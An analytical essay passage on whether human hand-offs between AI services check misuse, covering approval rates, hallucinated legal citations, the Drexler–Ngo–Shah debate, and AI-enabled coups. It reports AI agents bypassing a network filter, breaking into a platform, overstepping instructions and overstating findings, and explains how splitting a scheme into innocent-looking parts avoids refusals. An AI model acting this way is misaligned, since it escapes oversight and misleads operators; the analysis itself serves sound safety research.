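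An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests users catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and users refuse thirty. The approval rate is 97 percent whether those thirty include all ten dangerous requests or none of them. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and experimenters know this because they planted them. If nearly every request is harmless, it is right for users to approve nearly all of them. The rise from 93 to 97 percent doesn't show that users became less careful, since the models may have become better at proposing sensible commands. Neither figure includes commands that users have told the agent to stop asking about.

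Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to run a command. A plan shows more of the job than a single command does, so this would fit the idea that people judge a whole more critically than its parts. But users may also reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well they recognise harm.

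Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent where the automated check made the decisions. So some serious harm does get past people in ordinary work. It is hard to say how much, because flagged sessions aren't typical, users chose which mode to work in, and an AI model did the grading. The comparison also reflects how people usually behave. The automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic concedes that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for users who approve every action carefully.

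### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are a better test of whether people check outputs when they are supposed to, because they have a professional duty to read the cases they cite. Since 2023, courts have repeatedly found filings that cite cases an AI system made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these court decisions, which doesn't cover all filings (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). By November 2026 it held more than 2,000 decisions worldwide (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for all of 2025. In the United Kingdom, there were 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases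 & Fake Citations Tracker*). About 60 percent of the American cases involved people representing themselves, so the record is only partly about professionals.

In one American trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the court found that 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer said he ran the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Even after the court ordered him to explain, he didn't open the cases. His reply contained another false citation, and a further filing cited another invented case. The judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client. In October 2026 she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. One lawyer's behaviour is weak evidence of how most others respond.

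The count of such cases can't give a detection rate, because it leaves out every invented citation that a lawyer caught before filing and every one that nobody ever noticed. Suppose F drafts contain invented citations, lawyers catch a share d before filing, and opponents or judges catch a share e of the rest. If each of those cases leads to a decision in the database, the recorded number is

F × (1 − d) × e

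A record of 2,000 cases could come from 20,000 flawed drafts if lawyers catch 80 percent and courts catch half of the rest, or from 2,500 if lawyers catch 20 percent and courts catch all of the rest. The rising count may mean that lawyers check less, more people use AI, or judges and opponents have learned what to look for.

The record shows that a duty to check and the risk of a ruinous penalty don't prevent these failures. It also shows opposing lawyers catching fake cases, which they have a strong reason to look for because finding one helps their side. Nobody at the purchasing office's later hand-offs has a comparable reason to look for faults in the supplier list.

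### Does careful review use up the time that AI saves?

Relins and Birks argue that for much of the work that police forces want to give to general-purpose AI, careful human review defeats the purpose of using it. An older program built only to estimate the risk of reoffending, for example, gives an officer a score with a known error rate. The officer adds context that the program doesn't have, without repeating its work. A general-purpose model instead writes the analysis that the officer would have written. To find an error in it, she has to know the correct analysis already, in which case she didn't need the model, or work it out herself, which is the work the model was supposed to do for her. The force therefore saves time only to the extent that officers check less.

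People sometimes behave as this argument predicts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the system's. Some later checked more selectively, for example by looking at tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse.

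Relins and Birks's conclusion depends on how long checking takes, which they don't measure. If a task takes D minutes by hand and V minutes to check, and the AI's own time is negligible, the person saves a fraction 1 − V/D of the time. Using the AI saves little time when V is close to D, but for many tasks V is much smaller. For example, someone who has spent an hour failing to solve a sudoku can check a proposed solution in a minute or two.

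Anyone can look up whether a case cited in court exists, for example, and Hicks describes free tools that do this against real court records. If a lookup takes three minutes, the lawyer in *Flycatcher* could have checked all 60 citations in three hours. Checking ten at random would have taken half an hour and given him a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 14 invented cases. Researching and writing the brief by hand would surely have taken longer. So the argument from policing is wrong about this kind of fault, and the lawyer's failure had little to do with how much work checking takes.

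The argument is stronger for the other errors in court filings. Legal Reader reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 percent were invented cases and 20 percent were false quotations, which a reader can find by searching the text of the opinion. The rest were mostly misdescriptions of real cases, which a lawyer can catch only by reading the case. Hicks also mentions AI-written arguments that subtly hurt the client. A lawyer can spot one only by thinking through the client's position, which is most of the work of writing the argument. Software has a similar problem. Relins and Birks cite research in which AI-written code that passed its automatic tests was still often unfit for use.

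Even an incomplete review can be useful, however. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that checked AI-written drafts. The model caught 32 percent of the planted defects with one lookup, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine. Its prompt specified that a lookup took 3 minutes and an escaped error wasted 10 hours, so checking every line took 27 minutes and was worthwhile whenever the error rate exceeded 4.5 percent. The model followed its instructions about these tradeoffs, but people may choose differently, especially if they would spend the 27 minutes and somebody else would lose the 10 hours. An officer or clerk can also reject some outputs without knowing the right answer. For example, they can see that an office of twelve people won't use 400 chairs without redoing the forecast.

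In the purchasing office, some hand-offs take longer to check than others. Matching an invoice to a delivery note takes a minute. Confirming that every firm on the supplier list exists takes a few minutes more, but the clerk has to run the search again to find out whether the list leaves out a better supplier.

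## Will people stay between the services?

A clerk can catch a faulty file only if the office still has a clerk at that hand-off. Software can carry the files instead, which would make the purchasing office six times as fast. Soon after Drexler published his 2019 report on AI services, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether organisations would keep people in the chain anyway.

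### The chief executive and the board

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. But he expected strong pressure to cut people out for efficiency. His example is a chief executive who takes strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. Once she can't improve on the advice or the execution, the company has no reason to keep her. The separate services then merge into one system that makes and carries out decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

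Shah agreed with Ngo about decisions that need a fast response, as in combat or surgery, but was less convinced about strategy. He pointed out that people are averse to risk and that safety researchers were warning against handing control to AI. He expected, without much confidence, that people would stay in the loop for nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped solve problems on the scale of curing cancer or ending global poverty. He thought a company with an AI chief executive might outcompete its rivals, but doubted that the advantage would be large, because a human executive could let an AI adviser do most of the thinking and only check that the advice made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services. He compared this to following Google Maps nearly all the time while checking that it isn't sending you down a closed road.

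Whether checking slows a company much depends on how long everything else takes. Suppose the chief executive spends 8 hours checking a plan that then takes the company 480 working hours, or twelve weeks, to carry out. Removing her would make the whole process less than 2 percent faster, which few companies would think worth the risk. But if AI services carried out the plan a hundred times as fast, that work would take 4.8 hours, less time than her check, and removing her would make the whole process 2.7 times as fast. Shah's argument is therefore strong while carrying out decisions is slow, and gets weaker as AI speeds up that work too.

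A quick check must also be reliable. A driver can see a barrier across the road without the app's help, but a chief executive reading a market forecast may have only material from other AI services to compare it with. In the experiments on checking, most people accepted wrong answers that looked plausible.

Ngo replied that a person who only checks isn't meaningfully in the loop. He argued that the AI then runs the company while people stand ready to stop it, much as a chief executive today runs a company under a board of directors. Shah answered that people do have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they could expect over a superintelligent system pursuing a long-term goal. He accepted that an AI chief executive made of services would be risky, but thought the risk was of a different kind.

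Shah's answer is reasonable, but boards rely on other people to help them check a chief executive. A human chief executive needs employees to carry out her orders, and employees, auditors and regulators can tell the board things she would rather hide. If services do the employees' work, the board loses many of those people. A board that meets six times a year also doesn't slow what happens between meetings, and it checks only what reaches its agenda. Drexler would call the board's role guidance and monitoring. The bottleneck argument also needs participation, because it relies on someone being present at each hand-off.

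Another reason Ngo expected hand-offs to disappear is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that work. He thought it would be very uncompetitive to require people to specify, or even understand, what each part does and what passes between the parts. If he is right, a clerk would have nothing readable to check.

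He also pointed out that combining services to perform new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world. An AI "overseer" trained to do this would probably need very long episodes to launch and monitor complex plans, and if it had its own goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. Shah thought bounded services could do the overseeing too. Both came to see the main question as whether such tasks can be divided.

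### Fast decisions and strategic ones

Drexler makes a fuller case that people will keep the important decisions. He distinguishes tactical decisions, where speed is often critical, from strategic ones, where quality matters more. A missile-defence system or a high-frequency trading firm that waits for a person may lose, so competition favours machine control. Strategic decisions guide action over months or years, and they have higher stakes, less urgency and less clear criteria. If an AI system can make excellent strategic decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and people can choose among them without losing the benefit of the AI.

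Slow planning also does not prevent fast action. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades but includes plans for an immediate counterstrike. He argues that handing over decisions to AI at higher and higher levels would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, so senior decision makers will keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

This is persuasive for a decision that everyone can see is strategic, but an organisation can also settle its strategy through many small decisions. Suppose the purchasing office makes 400 purchases a year of about $50,000 each, and its director sees only those over $1 million, so she sees none of them. The scoring service sensibly gives bidders a few extra points if their equipment works with what the office already owns, but this means each contract a supplier wins makes its next win more likely.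 After two years the office has spent $40 million, mostly with one firm, and can't switch without replacing most of its equipment, though nobody chose to become dependent on that firm. The director could discover the dependence by reviewing the totals, and Drexler expects people to keep revising their strategies, but by then changing course is expensive. A clerk who handled the files might have noticed much earlier that the same firm kept winning.

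Drexler also accepts that a leader in a hurry might pick by instinct from a menu prepared by AI systems. She would keep her formal authority, but her choice would be only as good as the menu. If forty suppliers could do the job and the menu lists five, a service has rejected thirty-five before she looks. Drexler proposes building menus by Pareto criteria, dropping an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on one. That limits what a service can hide, but many of the forty may survive a comparison of cost, quality and delivery, and something still has to shorten the list. A service can also get a supplier onto the menu by understating its late deliveries.

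He thinks emergencies that require a superhumanly fast change of strategy will be rare, and adds that people could approve strategies that leave great flexibility for extraordinary circumstances. But AI systems could then be the ones deciding what to do in the very situations that nobody foresaw when approving the strategy.

Even if Drexler is right about senior decision makers, his argument applies to the director's job, not the clerks'. She might make one strategic choice a year while software carries out 4,000 hand-offs between services.

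### Why tools become agents

The essayist Gwern expects economic pressure to push people out of the chain. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares "tool AIs", which give people information to act on, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, Amdahl's law implies that better software can never make those decisions more than twice as fast. A rival without the overseer doesn't face that limit. As the AI improves, the gain from replacing the person grows, until a firm may prefer an AI that works without one even if it is worse in many other respects. Gwern therefore finds it unsurprising that people struggled to step in when trading software went wrong at the firm Knight Capital, since no firm in that business could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable.

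He adds that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also do anything a tool can, by giving an answer and taking no other action. If a supplier-search service can look up delivery records whenever it needs them, it will probably produce a better list than one that has to wait for a clerk to bring them. An office that keeps the clerk may therefore get worse results as well as slower ones.

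Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, is a useful test of Drexler's menu. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the program and won by choosing well among its suggestions. By Gwern's account, victories from about 2007 increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, so choosing from a menu of excellent moves no longer helped.

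A chess program may be better than any person at finding the winning move, but strategy, unlike chess, often has no fixed goal. Directors who choose between higher wages and lower prices are partly deciding what they want, so their choice can still be valuable when an AI is better at predicting the results of each option. This argument for keeping people involved doesn't apply to a clerk who pastes a supplier list into the next request, because she makes no such choice.

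Formal promises may not keep people in place either. Gwern describes the US military insisting that it would never use fully autonomous drones, while the workload threatened to turn human operators into rubber stamps. By 2019, he says, Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people could only audit afterwards. He grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

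### What users hand over

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, which reports on its own customers and uses its own models to classify much of what they do. Its Economic Index counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input, and as collaborative ("augmentation") if the user learns, gets feedback or works through the task with Claude. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that automated uses made up 77 percent of business uses through its API, which lets other software call the model, and about half of uses on the Claude.ai website.

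Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that collaborative use had risen slightly on both Claude.ai and the API, so the split has not since moved steadily towards automation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the collaborative share on Claude.ai rose from 52 percent in November 2025 to 53 percent in February 2026. It also reports that automation fell sharply in the API data, but attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified.

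These percentages are weaker evidence about hand-offs than they seem. If a clerk asks Claude to translate a contract and pastes the result into another request, the conversation counts as automated, but a person still carries out the hand-off. The API figure is more relevant because a program usually sends those requests, but it still doesn't show whether a person reads the answer before anything else happens.

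How much people stay involved depends heavily on the product. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude Code with the company's chat product and Cowork, an agent for general office work. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Across all outputs, about two thirds of the difference in autonomy came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and a gap remained when both groups used the same model. A company that switches products may therefore lose most of the steps where people are involved without anyone deciding to remove them.

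Some of the June data supports Shah. Users took about 1.5 times as many turns on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third, which suggests that people stay involved when the work is valuable. But users left more to Claude when they asked for apps, websites or presentations than when they asked for translations or calculations. Building an app involves many small choices, and when users leave these to Claude, the choices can add up to a strategy that nobody chose.

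Claude Code also provides a more direct measure, because users can turn off its requests for permission. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. About 62 percent of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some of these commands through, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

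Experience seems to make people more permissive. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study which found that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that more experienced users give the agent more autonomy. The study also found that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them in practice. As the headline suggests, these habits come mostly from programmers, who can often undo a mistake, while a purchasing office can't easily take back a payment.

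On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. It announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. The change removes a human check for users who approved each command by hand, but adds an automated one for those who had turned the requests off. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says that users of the automated mode at business customers complete about 25 percent more pull requests. Employers might therefore gain from it, though keen users may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, much as Drexler would.

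### Where agents still wait for people

Anthropic's own offices illustrate the pressure that Ngo and Gwern describe. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents employees worked with interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything the agents produced. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, call human attention the bottleneck.

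Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites a study which found that agents spend about 80 percent of session time waiting for human input. If that holds for a typical session, an infinitely fast model would shorten the session by only a fifth, while eliminating the waiting would shorten it by four fifths. Not all of this waiting involves checking.

Employees have responded partly by moving from participation to monitoring, in Drexler's terms. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and Wilmers and colleagues describe staff building tools to watch their agents' work.

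The same shift appears in AI research. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Leading a task means carrying it out from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic calculated these figures using ratings by its own models. The figures don't show how closely anyone supervised the work.

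OpenAI's figures suggest that people are still needed on longer jobs. The company said that more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range required human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). This gives people some leverage over long projects, but that leverage will probably shrink as the agents improve. An intervention may also help a bad project along rather than check it, as when someone gets a stuck agent working again.

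Outside the AI companies, the change is slower and sometimes meets resistance. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes some of the cases. One company tried to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process, and the reviewers resisted so much that managers considered offering them gift cards. The most successful firms broadened jobs so that one person could run a whole workflow. In the purchasing office, this would leave one employee in place of several clerks. She could see the whole purchase, but a manager planning something corrupt would have fewer people to persuade. The businesses were all Anthropic customers, chosen for variety, so the findings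 can't be used to estimate how common any of this is.

### Can people be put back?

Removing people from a process isn't always permanent. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After its own security incidents, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

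Further restrictions followed on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). These companies were competing fiercely, so the pauses are evidence against the idea that companies always put efficiency first. They fit Gwern's concession that fear of disaster can slow automation and support Shah's claim that people with authority can keep control of important decisions.

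But the companies imposed these restrictions after incidents, and the September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI had resumed its largest run. A pause also requires somebody who can stop everything at once. OpenAI's managers can halt a training run because the company controls the computers. A purchasing director can switch off her own office's script, but she can't switch off a supplier's or recall payments already sent.

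Stopping a chain does not by itself return people to its hand-offs. A pause adds a long delay, but it adds a check only if people use the time to examine what the agents have done. Once work resumes, the agents may again pass files along with nobody reading them. In August 2026, while OpenAI's managers were holding back its largest training run, Anthropic was replacing human approval of individual commands with an automated check for most new Claude Code users.

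## Does the bottleneck stop an operator who wants the scheme to succeed?

An honest but inattentive clerk who misses one rigged specification may still catch the next, but the manager who asked for the rigging will never object. If he carries out the hand-offs himself, he is the only person who sees the whole purchase. In the formula for detection, 1 − (1 − d)^n, d is the chance that he objects at any one of the n hand-offs. That chance is zero, so he provides no check however many hand-offs there are.

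The operator still reads the outputs, probably more closely than a clerk with a hundred other files would. If the supplier search turns up a firm that could beat his cousin's, he will notice and run the search again, so his attention makes the scheme more likely to work.

### What can the services see?

AI developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the services might refuse to help. But a service that writes the specification receives only a request for equipment with certain dimensions. Like the clerk who sees only that document, it has little reason to suspect rigging, and it would be useless to honest buyers if it refused all such requests. A model that would refuse a harmful project as a whole can therefore still carry it out in parts that each look legitimate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports a real case of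 this.

A refusal by a service also constrains a manager less than a refusal by a clerk, because the clerk remembers the manager's request and can tell the auditor. After a service refuses, its episode ends and the manager can try a different service.

The company that provides the services may be able to see more, because its logs can cover all ten calls. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) notes that some misuse may only become apparent over many sessions, so it recommends that AI developers record and review patterns of use in addition to training models to refuse. This monitoring could restore a check, but not at the hand-offs, and it doesn't help if the manager runs a model on his own computers.

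### What does the scheme still cost?

Without the check, only delay and friction remain, and a willing operator removes much of the delay. In the purchasing office, each hand-off took 30 minutes, and the file sat in a tray for 27 of them. A manager pushing his own scheme picks up the file at once, so ten hand-offs take him 30 minutes instead of 300, and the purchase takes 90 minutes instead of 360.

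The manager's work depends on how many tasks a service does in each episode. Suppose rigging a contract takes 200 small tasks in a row. At one task per episode, the scheme needs 200 episodes, with 199 hand-offs between them. At 20 tasks per episode, it needs 10 episodes and 9 hand-offs. If each hand-off takes 3 minutes, the manager's time falls from about ten hours to 27 minutes.

| Tasks per episode | Episodes | Hand-offs | Time for one contract | Time for thirty contracts |
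|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 199 | 10 hours | 299 hours |
| 5 | 40 | 39 | 2 hours | 59 hours |
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 27 minutes | 13.5 hours |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 9 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | none | none |

Long episodes fail more often, as chains with a single final review do, but the manager may still need fewer runs if he uses them. If each task succeeds 95 percent of the time and he reruns any episode that fails, he needs an average of about 28 runs of the 20-task episodes, compared with 211 runs of single tasks. Long episodes need fewer runs whenever each task succeeds more than about 85 percent of the time. This assumes that he can tell when an episode has failed, which is harder when the output is long.

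Longer episodes also show each service more of the scheme. A service that writes the specification, finds the suppliers, sets the deadline and counts the bidders in a single run sees all four signs of rigging and might refuse. The manager can avoid this problem by using a script to link the services, because he then doesn't have to make the hand-offs himself even when each episode is short.

Skill here means knowing both how to do each task and how to fit the tasks together. AI services have been supplying the first kind of knowledge for some time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, summarised the report's September 2026 edition as finding that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored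 hackers over lone criminals. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and according to WDBO, an American radio station, the company said they "aren't typical misuse". The cases show that unskilled people can now do such things, but they don't show how many do.

The second part of the skill may still be scarce. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk actors was "no longer technical skill but orchestration". This somewhat supports the idea of a composition bottleneck, since it suggests that most misusers can't link tasks well. However, the sample only includes people whom Anthropic caught, and the best orchestrators may be the hardest to catch. Their advantage may not last either, because a service that covers 20 tasks in one episode also has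 to work out how they fit together.

Fewer hand-offs mean fewer hours of labour to pay for, but the operator still has to pay for the services and for building any software that links them. If a script takes 40 hours to write and saves ten hours on each contract, the operator recovers the time after four contracts. Someone who wants to rig a single contract would spend less time doing the hand-offs manually, so the need for people to link services protects better against a one-off scheme than against one that an operator can repeat many times.

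The manager needs accomplices when the hand-offs take more time than he has. If he has to rig thirty contracts within a 40-hour week, 299 hours of hand-offs take eight people, so he needs seven accomplices. With 20 tasks per episode, he needs only 13.5 hours and can work alone. If each accomplice has a 5 percent chance of refusing or telling someone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of seven will refuse or tell is 30 percent. For a hundred accomplices, it is more than 99 percent. Longer episodes therefore save the manager wages and also reduce the number of people who might expose him.

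### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of a willing operator is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

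Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own, while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. Its post announcing the report says each hacking campaign required people at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points". People chose the targets and approved moves to more serious stages, such as starting an actual break-in and making the final choice of what to steal. Software carried results from one stage to the next and tracked progress, sometimes over several days. The group had therefore automated most of its hand-offs and kept people for what Drexler would call strategic decisions.

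Anthropic also gives approximate times for two parts of the operation. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. Even if the slowest review went with the fastest AI work, people accounted for only a seventh of the time, so removing them would have made the work at most 17 percent faster. The clerks in the purchasing office accounted for five sixths of the time. Anthropic's figures leave out any time results spent waiting for review, so the real delay may have been longer.

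The decisions also didn't take many people. If all thirty targets had each needed six twenty-minute decisions, the total would have been 60 hours, or a week and a half of work for one person. That doesn't include building the software, but it suggests that a much smaller group could have directed the attacks.

The most visible cause of delay for the operators was the AI's unreliability. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Similarly, the false compliance report that harms an honest purchasing office would also be a nuisance to a dishonest one. Unlike most of the people in the experiments on checking, these operators had a strong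 reason to catch errors, because a false result would waste their time. This friction did not act as a check on the campaign's purpose, and it will shrink as models make fewer mistakes.

Anthropic's account is open to question. The company did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other security firms could look for in their own records, which is partly why some outside security researchers doubted its claims. It could see what the group asked Claude to do, but not the hours that people spent on other tools, planning or checking results, so the human share of the whole operation could be well above 20 percent. A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also had to correct a claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic also sells the model, so it has an interest in people thinking that the model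 is powerful.

The case would matter even if people had done half of the work instead of the estimated fifth, because the AI would still have saved the group half of the labour. A more serious limitation is that the group was professional and well resourced, and already had willing staff. The campaign shows that such a group could operate with few human hand-offs, but it isn't direct evidence that a lone amateur could.

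Anthropic stopped the campaign, not the people who approved each next stage. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and it then spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts, and notified victims and the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. This fits Drexler's warning that advanced AI services could empower bad actors in ways both expected and "as-yet unimagined", but could also help people detect and defend against them. The defence was still slow compared with the attack, because the mapping took ten days, while one approval takes twenty minutes and the AI can finish the next stage the same afternoon.

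### Can AI replace the accomplices?

Accomplices matter most in abuses of power that would take thousands of people. Forethought argues that even dictators depend on others, because soldiers supply the force, civil servants carry out policy and workers keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or tell someone. Forethought's examples include the senior American officials who refused an order they considered unethical in the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, corporate whistleblowers, and soldiers who wouldn't join a coup.

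Davidson gives another example in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025). After a military coup in Ghana, the officers ended up handing power back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how the country was run. The officers had the weapons, but they couldn't run the country without other people's cooperation. The need for supporters also limits what a leader can openly attempt. According to Davidson, someone dismantling a democracy from within has to offer a plausible justification that supporters can rally behind.

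Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit. A leader could replace reluctant officials and soldiers with AI systems and robots that follow his orders, and later replace even the allies who helped him. Forethought calls such systems "singularly loyal". It describes two other dangers: AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

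An AI service can be loyal enough for a leader's purposes without caring about the leader for years, so this loyalty is compatible with the idea of bounded services. For example, a service might compile a list of political opponents when asked and then stop. It has no goal beyond its episode, but it has done a job that a civil servant might have refused.

The need for human accomplices has also been a less reliable limit than the simple arithmetic of leaks suggests, because that arithmetic assumes each accomplice decides independently. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. If nobody objects, the silence makes the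 claim more believable. A tenth of the army could succeed this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because none of them would know the others felt the same.

One public refusal may encourage thousands of people to refuse who might otherwise have stayed in line. An AI system that declines to take part in a coup but tells nobody may therefore do little to stop it. Davidson thinks controlling 10 percent of a country's military AI systems could be enough for a plotter if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

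Forethought says that all of this depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when it published the report in April 2025, and that replacing soldiers and officials also requires institutions to put such systems to work. *The coup that arrived early*, a later critical reading of the report, argues that Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 made the report's scenarios look like a description of the present. That argument is more convincing about exclusive access to powerful AI than about replacing human accomplices, because a company can hold a model with exceptional hacking abilities while every army and ministry still consists mostly of people.

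### Which steps still need people?

The best reply to the argument about accomplices is that a large scheme still needs people to carry it out, even if software can do the planning and paperwork. Somebody has to deliver goods, guard a building or sign as a company's legal representative. The operator also doesn't control the staff or procedures of banks, courts and registries. These people aren't his accomplices, but they can hold up the scheme even without knowing about it.

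Suppose ten of the 200 tasks in the rigged contract depend on outsiders, such as a bank employee who opens an account for the cousin's firm and a colleague who has to countersign the contract. If each episode covers 20 tasks, the manager's hand-offs fall from 199 to 9, but the scheme still needs all ten outsiders. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing a problem and stopping the purchase, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will, no matter how much the services can do per episode. The delays at the bank and the registry also stay the same, and soon account for most of the time the scheme takes.

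Forethought accepts that much of this is true today. Building a significant military force currently takes many people a long time, so others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge the state. South Korea's martial law crisis in December 2024 shows how much can depend on the people who carry out a physical step. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and prosecutors say he ordered soldiers to break into the National Assembly and open fire if necessary. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the soldiers at the building had to choose between obeying their elected president and refusing, without time to get a legal opinion. Even with better planning software, the president would still have needed their cooperation.

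The reply is much weaker for schemes that take place almost entirely on computers. The GTG-1002 operators could reach their targets over the internet and didn't need a bank clerk or a soldier. The outsiders who could have stopped them were the victims' security staff and Anthropic, but the attack could continue without approval from either. Online fraud needs an outsider when the money moves, but may need few before then.

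People at physical and legal steps also tend to see only a small part of the scheme. A courier who delivers a crate to the cousin's firm has no reason to refuse, and a registry clerk checks that the form is complete without asking why someone wants the company. The 5 percent chance of noticing may be far too high for them. Such people are a stronger check where the step itself is obviously serious, as it was for the soldiers in Seoul.

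Machines may eventually take over many of these jobs too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. Robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Forethought expects military competition to encourage automation, and thinks a war or other emergency could lead governments to deploy such systems with less scrutiny.

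Law and institutional rules could keep people at the important steps even then. Forethought suggests, for example, requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and preventing any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Some would be harder to remove because the leader would need the agreement of the legislature, the courts or the companies that supply the AI.

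## Can errors and deceptions add up to a scheme that nobody intended?

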